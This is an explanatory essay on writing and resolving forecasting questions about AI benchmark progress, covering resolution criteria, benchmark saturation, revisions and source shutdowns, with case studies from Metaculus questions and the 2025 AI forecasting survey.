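# How to compare AI models over time when the tests keep changing: fixed and revisable criteria in forecasting

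## Forecasting questions about AI and why their measures go out of date

A forecasting question is a question about the future that someone can settle later by looking at what happened. Forecasters answer with probabilities, and after the event a website or research group scores how close those probabilities came to the outcome. Metaculus, a website that collects such forecasts from the public, lists artificial intelligence (AI) among its main areas in its guide, *Question writing*.

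Many forecasting questions about AI depend on a model's score on a test, and tests can go out of date in ways that questions about elections or rainfall mostly avoid. A test that looked hard when the question's author chose it may be easy for every model by the time the question resolves. Its makers may also have rewritten it, or people may have stopped running it. Anyone who wants to compare models across several years has to decide in advance how to handle these changes.

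### The parts of a question

Forecasters might be asked, "Will any model score 90% on benchmark B by 31 December?" A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to measure what an AI model can do. If B has 500 programming problems worth one point each, a model must solve 450 to score 90%. The score depends partly on the harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and limits used to run the model on the test. The same model might solve 400 problems with a single attempt at each, but 455 if the harness lets it run its code, read the error messages and try again.

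As it stands, nobody could settle the question with confidence. It is unclear whether "any model" includes one that a company has tested but not released, and whether the date refers to the day of the test or the day someone publishes the result. It is also unclear whether a developer may report its own score and whether 89.6% counts as 90%. Resolution criteria are the written rules that settle such points. They usually name a resolution source, which is the page, dataset or body whose published result settles the question. Here, it might be a public leaderboard for B. The resolver is the person or body that applies the criteria and declares the outcome. The reason for this care, according to Metaculus, is that everyone should understand, both beforehand and afterward, which outcomes count.

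*Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a call for entries to a 2026 contest, gives three versions of a question, each better than the last. The first, "Will Congress do a good job?", is unusable. The second is whether the approval rating of Congress will be above 40% on 1 December 2026. The third is whether it will be above 40% in the first update of the *New York Times* tracker after that date. Naming the tracker avoids a dispute if pollsters disagree, but it also makes the question depend on one newspaper's page.

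If the page that a question depends on fails, the resolver may have to void the question, or close it without an outcome, unless the author wrote a fallback clause. This is a rule, fixed in advance, for what happens if the source or the measure changes or disappears. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, report that about 8% of Metaculus questions have historically been voided. They also had language models write 1,499 questions and hired an expert to settle a random 100 of them by hand. The expert voided three for lack of data. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of one figure, and in the other two cases the named source did not publish the figure. AI was not one of the main topics in their set, so the rate for benchmark questions may well differ, but a leaderboard can fail in the same ways.

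Voiding a question also loses an observation. Bosse and colleagues point out that each question yields a single outcome, and that it takes many questions to tell a well-calibrated forecast of 70% from a poorly calibrated one of 60%.

### Target and measure

Whoever wrote the question about B probably wants to know something else, such as whether AI models can do the work of a junior programmer. That capability is the target of the question, and the score on B is its measure, the observable result that stands in for the target. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (November 2023), Sempere reports that a colleague knew of at least five ways to turn "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence) into something observable. As a remedy, he suggests asking several overlapping questions about one target and combining the answers into an index. He concedes that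 this costs more, that forecasters find near-identical questions dull, and that some concepts stay ambiguous anyway.

*‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guide for people who propose research questions, recommends checking the wording with what it calls Philip Tetlock's "Clairvoyance Test". Tetlock is a psychologist who studies forecasting. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every future fact could give a definite answer without asking what you meant. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails, because even complete knowledge of the future wouldn't settle what counts as decline. The question about B passes once its criteria are filled in.

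A question can pass the clairvoyance test and still fail to measure what it was meant to measure. If the 500 problems and their solutions leaked onto the web and a company accidentally trained a model on them, the model might score 93%. The clairvoyant would answer "yes" at once, and that would be correct under the criteria, but nobody would have learned anything about junior programmers.

Faults on both sides of this line appear in Terraform and Goldhaber, in *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, a series of three posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, whose first part came out in August 2019. (Terraform is a user name, presumably that of Jacob Lagerros, since the web page of the first part credits Lagerros and Goldhaber with the work.) They sort faulty questions into six classes, and two of the six fail the clairvoyance test:

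- Ambiguity: a term such as "AGI" or "hardcoded knowledge" has several meanings.
- Underspecification: the criteria leave some possible outcome uncovered. One of their examples turns on a journal article finding that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. If the article finds this for business meetings but the opposite in most other settings, the resolver has no rule to follow.

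The other four classes can pass. In a spurious resolution, an odd event meets the question's wording but not its intention. One example is adapted from a real question on whether an incident in the South China Sea would cost lives. A warship that ran over a fishing boat by accident would resolve it as "yes". In a trivial pathway, most of the uncertainty comes from some unrelated cause. A question on when a program will play the game Angry Birds better than any human seems to be about reasoning over physical objects, but the answer depended on whether anyone competent would take it up, because few people were entering the yearly competition. A question with a badly tuned parameter teaches little, such as whether world investment in AI research will stay below $100 trillion. The last class is questions that reward a dishonest answer. A forecaster does best to give the lowest allowed probability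 that the world will end in 2024, because no one will lose points if it does.

To say how well a measure fits its target, they borrow a criterion from Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance. Let E be the important event and Y a "yes" under the criteria. Dafoe wants

P(not Y | not E) ≈ 1 and P(Y | E) ≈ 1,

so that the question rarely resolves "yes" without the event and rarely misses the event when it comes. A small calculation shows how much rides on this. Say that E has a probability of 10%, that the question catches it 90% of the time, and that it gives a false "yes" in 20% of the cases where E does not happen. Then

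P(Y) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27.

A perfect forecaster would answer 27%, nearly three times the probability of E, the event the author cares about. Even if the question resolves "yes", the chance that E has happened is only 0.09 / 0.27, or one in three. Better forecasting cannot fix this, because the error comes from the mismatch between the measure and the target.

### Four kinds of question, and what harms each

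Gil (2021) observes in *Types of specification problems in forecasting* that how a question is asked can greatly affect how informative the forecasts are. There are four common ways to ask about benchmarks.

A question can be about the score by a certain date, as the question about B is, or about when a model will first reach a threshold such as 90%. The *Long list of AI questions* has both kinds for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. One entry is about how much the best score will rise between 2023 and the end of 2027, and another is about when a model will reach the maximum. The second is riskier than it looks, because a single mistake in the answer key would keep a model that is always right from reaching the maximum. Other questions are about which company's model will top the leaderboard on a given date, such as 31 December. The last kind is about the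 gap between two groups of models, such as those whose parameters anyone can download and those that a company keeps to itself.

A benchmark can stop being the same measure in at least seven ways:

- Saturation: the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer tells them apart.
- Correction: the maintainers repair wrong answers or broken tasks.
- New version: the maintainers add or replace tasks, sometimes under the old name.
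- New harness: someone runs the same tasks with other prompts, tools or limits.
- Closure: the resolution source stops publishing or disappears.
- Leakage: tasks or answers get into the data on which developers train their models.
- Loss of interest: researchers move to another benchmark and stop running this one.

Corrections do the most harm to questions about when a model will reach a threshold. Suppose that 25 of the 500 answers in B are wrong, and that a model answered all 25 of those questions correctly but got no credit. Its score is 430 out of 500, or 86%. After the answers are corrected, its score rises to 455, or 91%, and the model crosses the threshold without having changed. A question about which model leads would probably have remained valid, as long as the maintainers rescored every model.

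Closure and loss of interest also affect threshold questions most, because these stay open longest. A question about the score on 31 December needs a working source only around that day, while a question about when a model will reach 90% needs a working source and continued submissions until one does. The *Long list of AI questions* includes a variant on whether progress on APPS, a set of programming problems, will stall for at least four years before the best accuracy on its interview-level problems reaches 30%. It defines a stall as an improvement of less than 2% in the best score over four years. If researchers stop using APPS, the best recorded score will stop changing, and the record will look the same to the resolver as it would in a real stall.

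A new version of a test mainly causes problems for questions about what score AI models will reach by a given date. Forecasters answer these by extending the trend in earlier scores. If the best results on version 1 were 60%, 68% and 75%, and the first result on version 2 is 41%, the earlier trend is little help, and people start to dispute which version the question refers to just when it should close.

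A new harness is the worst change for the question of who leads. Leaders are often only a few points apart, and one company may test its model with better tools than its rivals had, so the ranking partly reflects the testers' engineering. Saturation can also make the ranking unreliable. If two models score 98% and 97.6% on B, their order depends on two problems.

Saturation is most misleading when a question asks about the gap between two groups of models, because it makes the gap look smaller. If the best closed model scores 97% and the best downloadable one 95%, the measured gap is two points, even if a harder test would show a larger one. Plotted over time, the groups will appear to converge as both approach the maximum score. Leakage also distorts gaps, because models trained after a test's tasks leak may have seen them, while models trained earlier have not. A gap question also needs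 a rule for who belongs to each group, and that rule goes out of date too. Sempere defines a "leading lab" as one that, within the last two years, has carried out a training run within a factor of 100 of the largest ever at that time. This definition allows for new labs, but whoever resolves the question needs good data on the largest runs, and he warns that such data may not exist in future.

### How quickly a measure can run out

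ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark of visual puzzles in which the test-taker works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. In May 2025 OpenAI's model o3 scored 3.0% on it. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra, a rise of 92 points in sixteen months. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions written by specialists, have risen more slowly. On its text-only questions, they rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 61.4% by September 2026, a gain of 48 points over a slightly longer period.

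In the spring of 2025, a forecaster could have asked "Will any model score 90% by the end of 2026?" about both ARC-AGI-2 and Humanity's Last Exam. By the autumn of 2026, the ARC-AGI-2 question had little uncertainty left, while the top score on Humanity's Last Exam was still nearly 30 points below the threshold. The forecaster could not have guessed this from the starting scores, because ARC-AGI-2 started lower but reached the ceiling first.

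Even for ARC-AGI-2, the criteria leave a little uncertainty. The 95.0% comes from OpenAI's own table. A question that accepts developers' figures would resolve "yes" on it, but one that requires a score verified by the benchmark's maintainers could not resolve "yes" until they had verified one.

### Guessing which test researchers will favour

Terraform and Goldhaber identified the general problem in 2019, when the typical example was a game rather than a language exam. If a question names one benchmark, researchers may shift their attention to another, and forecasters will then spend their effort predicting that shift. Terraform and Goldhaber wanted forecasters to predict the speed of progress instead. They allowed that it may also be worth forecasting which benchmarks researchers will favor, but in a separate question that makes this aim clear.

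Their clearest example is Othello. Someone might have forecast in 2000 that by 2020 a program would play the game at a superhuman level after learning only from games against itself. The technique behind AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, could very plausibly have done it, but nobody had built the Othello player, so the forecast would have been strictly false. They propose asking about a hypothetical experiment instead: given the technology of 2020 and stated resources, would it seem more than 95% certain that someone who tried would succeed? Leaderboards can't settle such questions, so the series also set up a council of researchers to judge them.

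The project's first part was a shared dictionary of terms. *Scalable, collaborative resolution standards* (2019), by Parallel, the company behind the project, explains how an author adds a tag with a version number to a question so that readers know which edition of the definitions applies.

The third part was a free database of 76 questions about AI progress, with detailed resolution conditions and spreadsheets of relevant data. A column headed "Robustness" gave the compilers' own estimate of how far each question avoids the six faults. One that they rated "high" was whether, by 2021, a neural network would score at least 70% on a high school mathematics exam. Any of three things would have settled it as "yes":

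1. a credible report of such a score on the set of problems in a 2019 DeepMind paper;
2. a judgement by experts that a competent laboratory could, with 95% likelihood, build such a model if it tried;
3. a result on another benchmark that experts judged, with 95% confidence, to be equally impressive.

The first route alone would have been an ordinary benchmark question. The second covers the Othello case, in which the ability exists but nobody demonstrates it, and the third covers a change of fashion. The second and third bring the measure closer to the target, but they make the question pass the clairvoyance test less clearly, because the clairvoyant now has to foresee what a group of experts will think, and forecasters have to guess at it.

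All three routes only add ways to reach "yes", so they help when a question would miss a real event but don't prevent a false "yes". The compilers acknowledged this gap. The best-performing program on a benchmark tends to overstate progress in its field, because choosing the highest score also favours programs that fit the quirks of that benchmark. The compilers had no good default rule for settling such cases.

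## Criteria fixed in advance

The 2019 database let experts decide part of what would count as "yes". Most forecasting questions instead use a fixed criterion. When the question opens, its author sets the measure, source, threshold and date, and nobody may change them afterward. For benchmark B, the criterion might be "at least 450 of the 500 problems in the edition of 1 March, according to the public leaderboard at noon on 31 December". If someone shows in June that 25 of the March edition's published answers are wrong, the resolver still uses them.

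With a fixed criterion, the resolver may still have to judge whether an unusual result falls under it, but can't replace it with a better one.

### The argument for leaving criteria alone

The argument has three premises:

1. People can score a forecast only against a definite outcome.
2. Forecasters can't put a sensible probability on a "yes" unless they know what will count as one.
3. Anyone who changes the criteria later may do so to favour someone, or because they already know how things are turning out.

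If all three are true, the author should settle the criteria at the start and then leave them alone.

The Brier score, a common scoring rule, illustrates the first premise. The penalty is the square of the distance between the forecast and the outcome, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. A forecast of 70% gets a penalty of 0.09 if the answer is "yes" and 0.49 if it is "no". If the resolver voids the question, the forecast gets no score. But a definite outcome doesn't require a fixed rule, since a committee that rewrites the criteria in October can still announce a clear "yes" in December. The first premise therefore only supports clear outcomes. The October rewrite is a problem because of the second premise, since a forecaster who said 70% in March was answering a different question from the one the committee settled.

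Forecasters could allow for such changes, which is the main objection to the second premise. Say that a forecaster gives 70% under the original rule and 40% under a stricter one, and sees a 25% chance that the committee will adopt the stricter rule. The right answer is then

0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.625.

This is a good forecast, but it mixes a view about AI with a view about a committee, and a reader can't separate the two. Forecasts under fixed criteria can have a similar problem. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, many respondents were partly predicting what companies would publish. They expected companies not to publish high scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, because such scores would bring scrutiny. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives this as one likely reason why the median forecast was 20 points too low.

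As for the third premise, suppose that the best model has reached 89% by November. A proposal to lower the threshold to 88% would now decide the outcome, and everyone on the committee would know whom it helped. In March the same proposal would have been a technical detail. Someone still has to interpret fixed rules, and bias can enter there, but a written rule leaves less room for it, and organisers can take precautions. Eli Lifland, who was in charge of deciding the outcomes of the 2025 survey, committed to staying anonymous on its leaderboard, as he explains in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, so he would get no public credit there from a generous ruling.

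The three premises are about fair scoring. A question can meet all of them and still gradually stop measuring what it was meant to measure as forecasters wait for the outcome. This could have happened to the best-known AI question on Metaculus, which was posted more than six years ago.

### Metaculus's question on weakly general AI

In January 2020, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date on which someone would first devise, test and publicly announce such a system. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reprints the full text. A single system has to do four things, all of which the author thought a typical college-educated person could easily do:

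- Turing test: reliably pass a test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.
- Winograd schemas: score at least 90% on a robust set of sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The jug didn't fit in the cupboard because it was too tall", for example, "it" is the jug.
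- SAT mathematics: do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam. The system must work from images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- Montezuma's Revenge: learn this old Atari video game from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", which is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs. It should, for instance, be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. A demonstration would settle the question, and so would a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system can do all four. If people disagree about whether a system meets these fixed criteria, the author and two AI experts of his choice vote.

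Metaculus still listed the question as open in late July 2026. The question resolves only as a whole, so there is no official ruling on which of the four criteria any system has already met.

The SAT score now looks easy to reach. By the end of 2025 the best result on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days, was 40.7%, and a model that can do this should cope with school mathematics. The limit on training data is much harder to check, because past exams are all over the web and outsiders can't count how many are in a developer's data. A model could therefore reach the required score without anyone outside the company knowing whether the result counts. Like the SAT score, the Winograd criterion is probably not what keeps the question open, since any comparable set on which people score at least 90% is accepted. Commentators point to the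 other two criteria.

*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, an essay from before the release of GPT-5, ranks the Turing test as the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weak point can keep pressing on it. In the 2018 final, four judges each questioned a chatbot and a person over four 25-minute rounds. To win a silver medal, a chatbot had to fool half of the judges. A chatbot would also have to hide some of its abilities, since few people can give the exact population of Norway when asked.

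The contest took place once more in 2019, in a very different format without judges, and then ended. Later experiments are hard to compare with it. In one, cited in a comment on *AGI When?*, a page on Manifold, where people bet on such questions, participants took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Another comment points out that those conversations lasted only five minutes. Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* that people disagree about whether language models have passed a Turing test of any kind, then tries to sort out the dispute.

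The 2020 question on weakly general AI could stay open after the Loebner Prize ended because the words "of the type" allow a similar test to be held without the prize. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), which opened in September 2021, two years after the last contest, used the award itself as its measure. Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031, and the question resolved as ambiguous. A later copy of the page dates the resolution to 27 October 2021, about a month after the question opened. For the 2020 question, however, someone has to organise a test, and the three voters may have to decide which year's rules it should follow.

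*Montezuma's Revenge.* The essay *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* attributes the delay to this criterion and describes the question as "resolved in spirit since 2020". Other forecasts about the game have also been too optimistic. In early 2021, 35 people forecast the highest score that a program without special knowledge of the game would reach by February 2023. Their median in Metaculus' *What will the highest score of any ML model that is un-augmented* (2021) was 1.08 million points. The outcome was 43,791, the bottom of the answer scale. In a December 2024 copy of Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge*, the median date for learning the game in under 30 minutes was July 2025. By August 2025 the median was February 2026, a shift of seven months in about eight months.

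The game may simply be hard to learn quickly. Or few laboratories may still care about it, in which case, as with Othello, someone could build the system but nobody has. The clause about developers' statements gets round this only if a company is willing to vouch for a result in a game it has no commercial reason to play.

### Do forecasters answer the question as written?

The community median is the date that divides the forecasters' combined probability in half. In February 2025, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was 21 October 2027. By the end of August it was 19 April 2027, and by the end of October it was back at 17 October 2027. On the site's list of questions from late July 2026, it was 23 August 2028.

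The passing of time alone could explain this change, without any loss of confidence in AI. The August 2025 forecast put 25% of the probability before 9 January 2026, 50% before 19 April 2027 and 75% before 5 June 2030. Assuming straight lines between those points, about 36% of the probability was on dates that had passed by late July 2026 without an outcome. Removing those dates and leaving the rest of the forecast unchanged would move the median to around the middle of 2029. The actual median was almost a year earlier, so forecasters had, if anything, become more optimistic about the time remaining.

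A common complaint is that these forecasters see "general AI" in the title and give the date when they personally expect artificial general intelligence, instead of answering the question. An earlier Metaculus title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, would have encouraged this.

One way to test the complaint is to compare the forecast with forecasts for its parts. A system that meets all four criteria meets each of them, so for any date t,

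P(all four by t) ≤ P(any one of them by t).

In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* stood at 60%. Two months later, forecasters gave a 25% chance that weakly general AI would arrive by Christmas 2025, which is compatible with the first forecast. Forecasts for the site's stronger question on general AI are also compatible with those for a Turing test. As reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the stronger question requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test. Its median was June 2033 in October 2025, while Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of May 2029. But compatibility is a lenient check, because someone who ignored the criteria and happened to give a late date would also pass it.

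Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median date for the weakly general AI question moved ten months later, while the median for the stronger general AI question moved eight months earlier, to October 2032. If forecasters had a single idea of AGI in mind for both, the two dates should have moved in the same direction. This is only weak evidence against the complaint, because the passing of time pushes back a near date more than a distant one.

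There is better evidence of careless reading in the 2025 survey. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in it, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she mistook a question about annualized revenue, meaning December's revenue times twelve, for one about revenue for the whole year. She doubts that this caused her error, since she had probably just multiplied the starting figure she was given. Epoch AI also found respondents who predicted average scores on a machine learning benchmark above 1.82, the highest that seemed possible. If good forecasters misread a question with one number in it, some of the 1,800 or so people who answered the weakly general AI question have surely misread its four criteria and list of conditions. Nobody can tell from these cases how far that shifts the median.

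An experiment could measure how much the title influences forecasters. Researchers could show half of a group the four criteria under the present title and the other half the same criteria under a neutral title such as "Four tests", then compare the two groups' median forecasts. An easier method would be to count how many of the comments on the question, which numbered 565 by October 2025, mention any of the criteria.

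Careful forecasters wouldn't solve the problem for a reader who sees only the question's title. The price on a small Manifold betting market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, implied a 76% chance that even the stronger question would resolve because of a system the market's author would not call AGI.

### A survey that lasted one year

The 2025 survey also used criteria set in advance, but respondents had to look only about a year ahead. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran the survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Some of the rules were strict. The Cybench question covered only the 40 tasks that existed in August 2024, even if the maintainers later changed the benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, only a model's first attempt counted.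 This excluded the 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for its model o3, a score that Binksmith and colleagues describe as the best of five attempts.

Epoch AI published the results for the five benchmarks. On RE-Bench, the code that a model starts with scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1, so a model that does better than the expert's solution scores above 1.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
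|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Faults in real Python software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI concludes that the median forecast was mostly right, with Cybench as the one exception. That is slightly generous, because Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld outcome as 66.3% and later raised it to 72.6%, which makes the error more than 12 points. The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was also partly luck. OpenAI announced o3, with a FrontierMath score of about 24%, while the survey was open. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% too low, and the median made after it was about 10% too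 high.

The forecasters judged their own uncertainty well. Some of them gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On average across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these ranges did contain it, with shares from 70.0% for Cybench to 87.0% for SWE-bench Verified. This check was possible only because the outcomes were definite, which is a real advantage of fixed criteria.

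However, the organisers did not follow all of their criteria exactly. Anthropic, which produced the winning Cybench result, had set up only 39 of the 40 tasks, and its model solved 32 of them. This hardly matters, because the score with all 40 tasks would have been either 80% or 82.5%. The missing tasks matter more for RE-Bench. The question, like Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, was about "the original 7 RE-Bench tasks", but the 1.13 is an average over five. If the model had made no progress on the other two, its average over all seven would have been 0.81. If it had reached the highest scores that seemed possible on any two of the tasks, the average would have been about 1.53. The forecast of 1.1 may therefore have been excellent or some way off.

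### The questions that OpenAI's revision overtook

Four more questions in the survey depended on OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company used to rate how dangerous its models could be. It had four areas of risk and four levels, from low to critical. Respondents gave the probability that OpenAI would report a higher level in each area by the end of 2025. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework with one that tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

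Two of the questions resolved "yes" because OpenAI had already reported "medium" for cybersecurity and for model autonomy under the old framework. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues announced that the questions on two other areas of the old framework, persuasion and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, would resolve as ambiguous, since the new framework left out persuasion and tracked CBRN differently.

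The persuasion question ended without an outcome, but the organisers eventually resolved the CBRN question as "yes". AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) notes that OpenAI had by then raised its rating for biological capabilities to "high". The ruling can reasonably be defended, because the old definition rated a model "high" if it could help someone with basic training create a CBRN threat, and a biological threat is a CBRN threat. However, the text of the question called for a "high" score on CBRN, a rating that OpenAI no longer gave. The median forecast had been 30%, so under the Brier score the decision gave the median forecaster a penalty of 0.49 instead of none.

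Metaculus had questions with the same wording but a different outcome. In a July 2026 copy of Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, the CBRN question stood at 10% and was still unresolved. Two resolvers had thus treated the same text differently, and one had also changed its decision. OpenAI's framework had changed while the text stayed the same, and so far only forecasters on one of the sites had been penalized.

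The persuasion question is also evidence about whether forecasters read the criteria. In November 2025, seven months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion, Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* still showed a 52% chance that the company would report a "high" score in that area by the end of the year. Some forecasters may have made their forecasts earlier and forgotten them. Whatever the reason, the number did not help anyone who wanted to know how persuasive AI models were becoming.

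### When a source disappears

Unlike OpenAI's framework, Papers with Code had no successor from the company that owned it. The website linked research papers to their software and kept tables of the best results on each benchmark. According to Coursera, an online education company, it had more than 1,500 leaderboards when it shut down in July 2025. *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*, published by CodeSOTA, a site that offers itself as a replacement, dates the closure to 24 or 25 July and attributes it to Meta, the owner. The old data are still public, but the live leaderboards are gone.

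A forecasting question written in 2023 might be about the best score on some benchmark on 31 December 2025, "according to Papers with Code". The resolver could use the last archived table, which would miss five months of progress. They could instead use the new site under the old name, which Hugging Face's *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* describes, but the site's maintainer adds results gradually, so the best model might be missing. They could also void the question. These options could lead to a "no", a "yes" and no outcome, respectively, and a fixed criterion without a fallback clause gives the resolver no way to choose between them.

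Papers with Code started in 2018 and lasted about seven years. Forecasters could safely have relied on it to settle a question due by the end of 2024, but not one with a ten-year horizon.

### How much the length of the wait explains

If a source has a 10% chance of failing each year, it has a 90% chance of lasting through a one-year question but only a 53% chance of lasting six years (0.9⁶). This would explain why most questions in the 2025 survey had clear outcomes, while the question about weakly general AI depends on a contest that no longer exists and an exam rule that nobody can check.

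Other questions don't fit this pattern as well. The persuasion question lost its source within five months of the survey's opening. The question on the Loebner medal could not work even when it opened, because the contest had already ended. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%*, about an early version of the ARC puzzles, allowed dates almost to the year 2200 and resolved without trouble in December 2024. A criterion about Atari games from a 2016 survey of AI researchers was still usable in 2020, when AI Impacts' *Atari early* judged that AI had probably met it. The survey had defined a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to try, so the criterion didn't depend on anyone's interest in the game.

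These cases suggest that it matters a great deal who must keep producing the results a question relies on. Developers were eager to publish high ARC scores. The persuasion question needed OpenAI to keep issuing ratings in a format it had its own reasons to change, and the Loebner question needed a small contest to keep running. A question's author can often judge such incentives when the question opens. Relying on someone with little incentive to continue is riskier over a long horizon, but it is still a risk over a short one.

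Comparing weakly general AI with the 2025 survey can't show how large each effect is, because the two differ in more than their horizons. Weakly general AI combines four criteria, while the survey has separate questions with single numbers. The survey's organiser was also ready to accept five tasks in place of seven. The survey's five benchmark results are not independent successes, since they all come from the same year and a handful of companies. A better test would need many questions, and Metaculus could sort its voided questions by how long they had been open and what kind of source they used. If time is the main cause, the share of voided questions should rise with the horizon even among questions that rely on the same kind of source.

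## When a benchmark changes but keeps its name

A leaderboard can stay online for years while its maintainers change the test behind it. The Intelligence Index, for example, is a single score that the company Artificial Analysis calculates for each model from about ten benchmarks. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on 3 September 2026 and 53 six days later. Between those dates, Artificial Analysis moved the index from version 4.1.1 to 4.2 and then to 4.3, according to the version history in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The answer to a forecasting question about whether Astra would score "60 or more" would therefore depend on the day the resolver checked the index.

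### When two versions are the same measure

A reasonable criterion is that two versions of a test are the same measure if the same models, run the same way, get the same scores on both, or scores related by a known conversion. Suppose that model i scores xᵢ on the old version and yᵢ on the new one. The criterion requires an increasing function f such that

yᵢ = f(xᵢ) for every model i,

apart from the small differences that appear whenever someone repeats a test. If f(x) = x, old thresholds carry over unchanged. If f(x) = x + 5, a threshold of 60 becomes 65.

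The words "run the same way" rule out a change of harness. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) points out that the model scored 62.7% on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 with the default harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. Without that condition, two scores on the same test might not measure the same thing.

If one model beats another on the old version of a benchmark but clearly loses to it on the new one, no increasing function can map the old scores to the new ones, so the scores can't be converted.

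Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. When every model scores close to zero on both versions, the scores will agree whatever the tasks are. Models that are good at one thing also tend to be good at others, so a mathematics test and a programming test might rank the same ten models identically. The tests still measure different things, and a new model trained mainly on mathematics would rank higher on the mathematics test than on the programming test. A conversion between versions therefore also has to predict the scores of models that weren't used to derive it.

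### Four kinds of change

Maintainers can change a test in four ways, which differ in how much work it takes to bring old scores up to date:

- Corrected answer key: the tasks stay the same, so the maintainers can mark saved answers again.
- Changed scoring rule: they can often mark saved answers again here too, but under a different idea of what deserves credit.
- Changed weighting: they only have to recalculate the average.
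- Changed task set: they have to run the models again.

In January 2026, Epoch AI fixed two faulty problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the grading program for one problem was wrong, so the staff regraded the saved answers and gave credit to five models or settings. The other problem itself contained a mistake, which meant the models had answered the wrong question and Epoch AI had to run them again on the corrected version. Two models solved it, but Epoch AI reran only those that had scored over 10%, so any weaker model that could have solved it got no credit.

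Changing the scoring rule can change a model's score substantially, even when the model's work stays the same. AutomationBench-AA is a set of 657 office tasks, such as updating a customer's record across several programs. Artificial Analysis gives a model credit for the share of each task's objectives that it completes, but no credit for a task if it breaks one of that task's prohibitions. Astra scored 68.5% under this rule. Its score for the same work is 41.6% if a task counts only when the model completes every objective.

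Changes in weighting can have a small effect by comparison. One part of the Intelligence Index rewards models for not inventing facts. Astra was 41 percentage points better at this than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. When Artificial Analysis raised the weight of this part from 4% to 5%, the advantage it gave Astra grew from 1.6 points to 2.1.

### FrontierMath, SWE-bench and ARC-AGI-3

Version 2 of FrontierMath, which Epoch AI released on 12 June 2026, corrected answers and changed the task set. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of all problems. According to the changelog, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed another 5 from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4, for a total of 147 out of 350. This left 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Forecasters had about a month's warning, because a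 May notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

Scores rose, while the ranking stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcement. A conversion between the versions is therefore at least possible, and Epoch AI uses one. For its index that estimates a single score per model from many tests, Epoch AI rescales old results as if no model could have earned credit on a faulty problem. With an error rate of 43% in Tiers 1–3, the highest possible score on version 1 is 57%, so

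converted score = old score / 0.57.

A score of 40.7% settled the FrontierMath question in the 2025 survey. The formula converts that score to about 71%, so the median forecast would have been about 30 points too low on a corrected test.

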